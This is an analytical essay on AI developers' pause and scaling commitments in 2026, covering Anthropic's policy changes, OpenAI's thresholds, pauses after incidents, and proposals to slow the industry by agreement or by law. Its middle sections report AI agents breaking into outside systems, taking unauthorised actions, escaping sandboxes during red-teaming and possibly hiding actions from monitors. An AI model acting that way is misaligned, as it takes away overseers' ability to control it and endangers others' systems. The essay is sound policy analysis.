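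Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then press the American government to act.

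The rules did change what Anthropic built. To meet the third safety level, it developed programs that check requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it began using them in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, in explaining the third version of the policy, that the company could afford these safeguards. It expected later levels to be much harder to meet. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

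Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, before reaching those levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
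| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay cover very few models. Anthropic used "highly capable" to mean a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model could be dangerous long before that. The new policy also leaves out cyberattacks, which earlier versions had listed only as something to keep assessing. The ability to break into computer systems would therefore not be enough on its own to trigger a promised delay.

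The promise to match careful competitors is also easy to escape. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence for each, the chance of getting it for all five would be only 33% (0.8^5).

Anthropic later softened this impression. In April it added that it might pause in other situations, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it said it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, though this wording does not require a pause.

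### Was Anthropic right to drop it?

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's restraint could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Amodei had used the same reasoning to argue for building large models quickly. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

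Anthropic also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but such uncertain results were unlikely to persuade many of them.

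Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could force it to accept enormous costs or stop work. A company without a pause commitment has less reason to understate the danger. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and may state in it that a risk is too high even if it decides to go ahead.

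The same argument shows why the old promise to pause was valuable, since a leading company that stopped work and lost money would attract more attention than a report admitting to an unacceptable risk. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have persuaded others to act, and worried that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to view the change more favourably because they preferred the company to be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

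Others felt deceived, including one critic who recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments and now expected its safety work to interfere little with its business plans. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, acknowledged that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause.

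Anyone could read the exception in the old policy, which partly defends Anthropic against the charge of dishonesty. But Anthropic benefited from people believing the promise was firm, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct that belief. They also point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the policy change affects future models most. The earlier policy worked while Anthropic could follow it without sacrificing too much, but nobody learned whether the company would have followed it if that had meant sacrificing much more.

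### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets two levels for each kind of dangerous ability it covers. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

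OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Like Anthropic, it did not want to be the only company bound by strict rules.

A model that reaches a threshold can still go on sale. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyberattacks, but still released it. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI itself judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so a Critical rating puts pressure on the company to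 improve them, but outsiders cannot use it to block the release.

### What the companies held back in 2026

The table sets out the main cases at the two companies for which the length or the trigger is known.

| Stage | What the company held back | From whom | How long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Its own researchers | Two weeks in the summer | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems |
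| Training | Anthropic: some higher-risk training environments | Its own researchers | Several weeks in the summer | Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests |
| Training | OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Its own researchers | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Release | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The public | Open-ended; OpenAI had planned to release it in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
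| Features | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Everyone except a small group of testers | Open-ended, from its release in September | The Critical rating |

Restricting a model's features usually costs a company less than other forms of restraint. OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra for programming, research and office work while the public version refused advanced hacking requests. It gave up some sales to security professionals but kept most of the market.

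Limiting who gets a model costs more, because the company gives up sales to everyone else. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit security flaws remarkably quickly, but could still learn from the small group who used it. Both companies' decisions resemble the controlled access that OpenAI had adopted for GPT-3.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in 2026 that a company under commercial pressure can hold back a nearly finished product. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report of the decision on 28 September, at about the time OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion. A better model could have impressed investors, but one that exceeded its instructions might have damaged customers' systems and caused a scandal during the fundraising, so caution also served OpenAI's business. The company also still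 had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

A pause in training does not immediately take anything away from customers, but it delays every later model that depends on the work and can leave expensive chips idle. Anthropic's compute commitments for the next year come to about $190 million a day. Leaving all that compute idle for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would waste about $2.1 billion. The real cost would be much lower because customers would keep using their share. Leaving it all idle for a full year would waste almost $70 billion, about as much as Anthropic earns in a year at its third-quarter rate.

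The pauses were short partly because of these costs and partly because the companies had narrow aims. Anthropic said it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it tests models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It did not set out to solve the general problem of controlling advanced AI before starting again. Before the summer, it had argued that advances in AI abilities did not require an immediate pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

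Both companies made changes that took resources from other work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, starting in April, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically stops the work if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

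Neither company had enough protection in place before its models acted outside their limits. The pauses in the summer and September all followed incidents, so they are evidence that the companies will respond to a visible failure. They are weaker evidence that either would stop because of a danger it expected but had not yet seen. OpenAI came closer to doing that when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests.

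### OpenAI starts training again

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, the company said in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and restricted internet access. It said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could easily use while evading its monitors.

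The pause therefore led to real repairs, though most of the evidence that they were sufficient comes from OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had separately found several weaknesses in a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

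OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. During those three weeks, a competitor waiting for OpenAI to restart would not have learned from its public statements that it already had. Such a delay matters little when a company pauses alone to fix its own security, but it would matter a great deal if several companies had agreed to pause together.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

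In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, including Musk, who founded xAI the same year. Critics objected that a pause would hold back innovation and help anyone who refused to take part.

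Anthropic raised the idea again in June 2026. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, wrote that governments and developers should be able to decide together to slow down. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that they compared the idea to controls on nuclear weapons, but conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A company that secretly continued could take the lead. They suggested that laboratories might check on one another.

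In July, employees of leading laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei followed on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gave safety research "even an extra year or two". Even one extra year would be about 33 times as long as OpenAI's 11-day pause.

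Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators, such as METR, on-site access to their work. They would then coordinate the pace of development, and eventually countries would cooperate too. Anthropic committed only to the first step, as Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, a blog post on the essay. The evaluators might help with the later steps, because a company is more likely to wait if someone it trusts can tell it whether its competitors are waiting.

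Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but a company may still be unwilling to keep waiting if its competitors continue.

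President Donald Trump opposed mandatory restraint. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he signed a White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. Auditors might expose a company that ignored its own rules, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Its measures would not stop a company from training its next model as fast as it could.

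Anthropic made clear to investors that it would not slow down on its own. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would accept the embedded evaluators but thought the other measures were useful only if the whole industry took part. Its position was now close to the one in the February version of its scaling policy, although Amodei was arguing for a slowdown much more openly.

### A speed limit set by law

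At the end of November, two weeks after the share sale, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes through all five:

- requirements for companies to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators with access like that of employees
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
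- measures to pace the most advanced development more generally.

Company promises cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei used to explain the 2022 delay, but a law could, if it set a large enough penalty for releasing too early. In the earlier example, with a fine of 3, a company that released while its rival waited would get 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by waiting too. If both released, each would get −2 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 it would get by waiting while its rival released. Each company would therefore prefer to wait, whatever the other did.

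The fine works only if the government can detect a violation and every serious competitor has to obey. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, focuses on the second condition in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an American law alone would not gain enough time. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek an international agreement. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

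Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Lifland disagree partly about how much safety research is still needed. If another year or two would be enough, the United States might be able to slow down without losing its lead, but if researchers need ten years, China would have to slow down too.

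Even the American law would need political support that Amodei did not yet have. Congress would have to pass it, and Trump, who could veto it, had vowed in September never to "stifle" AI.
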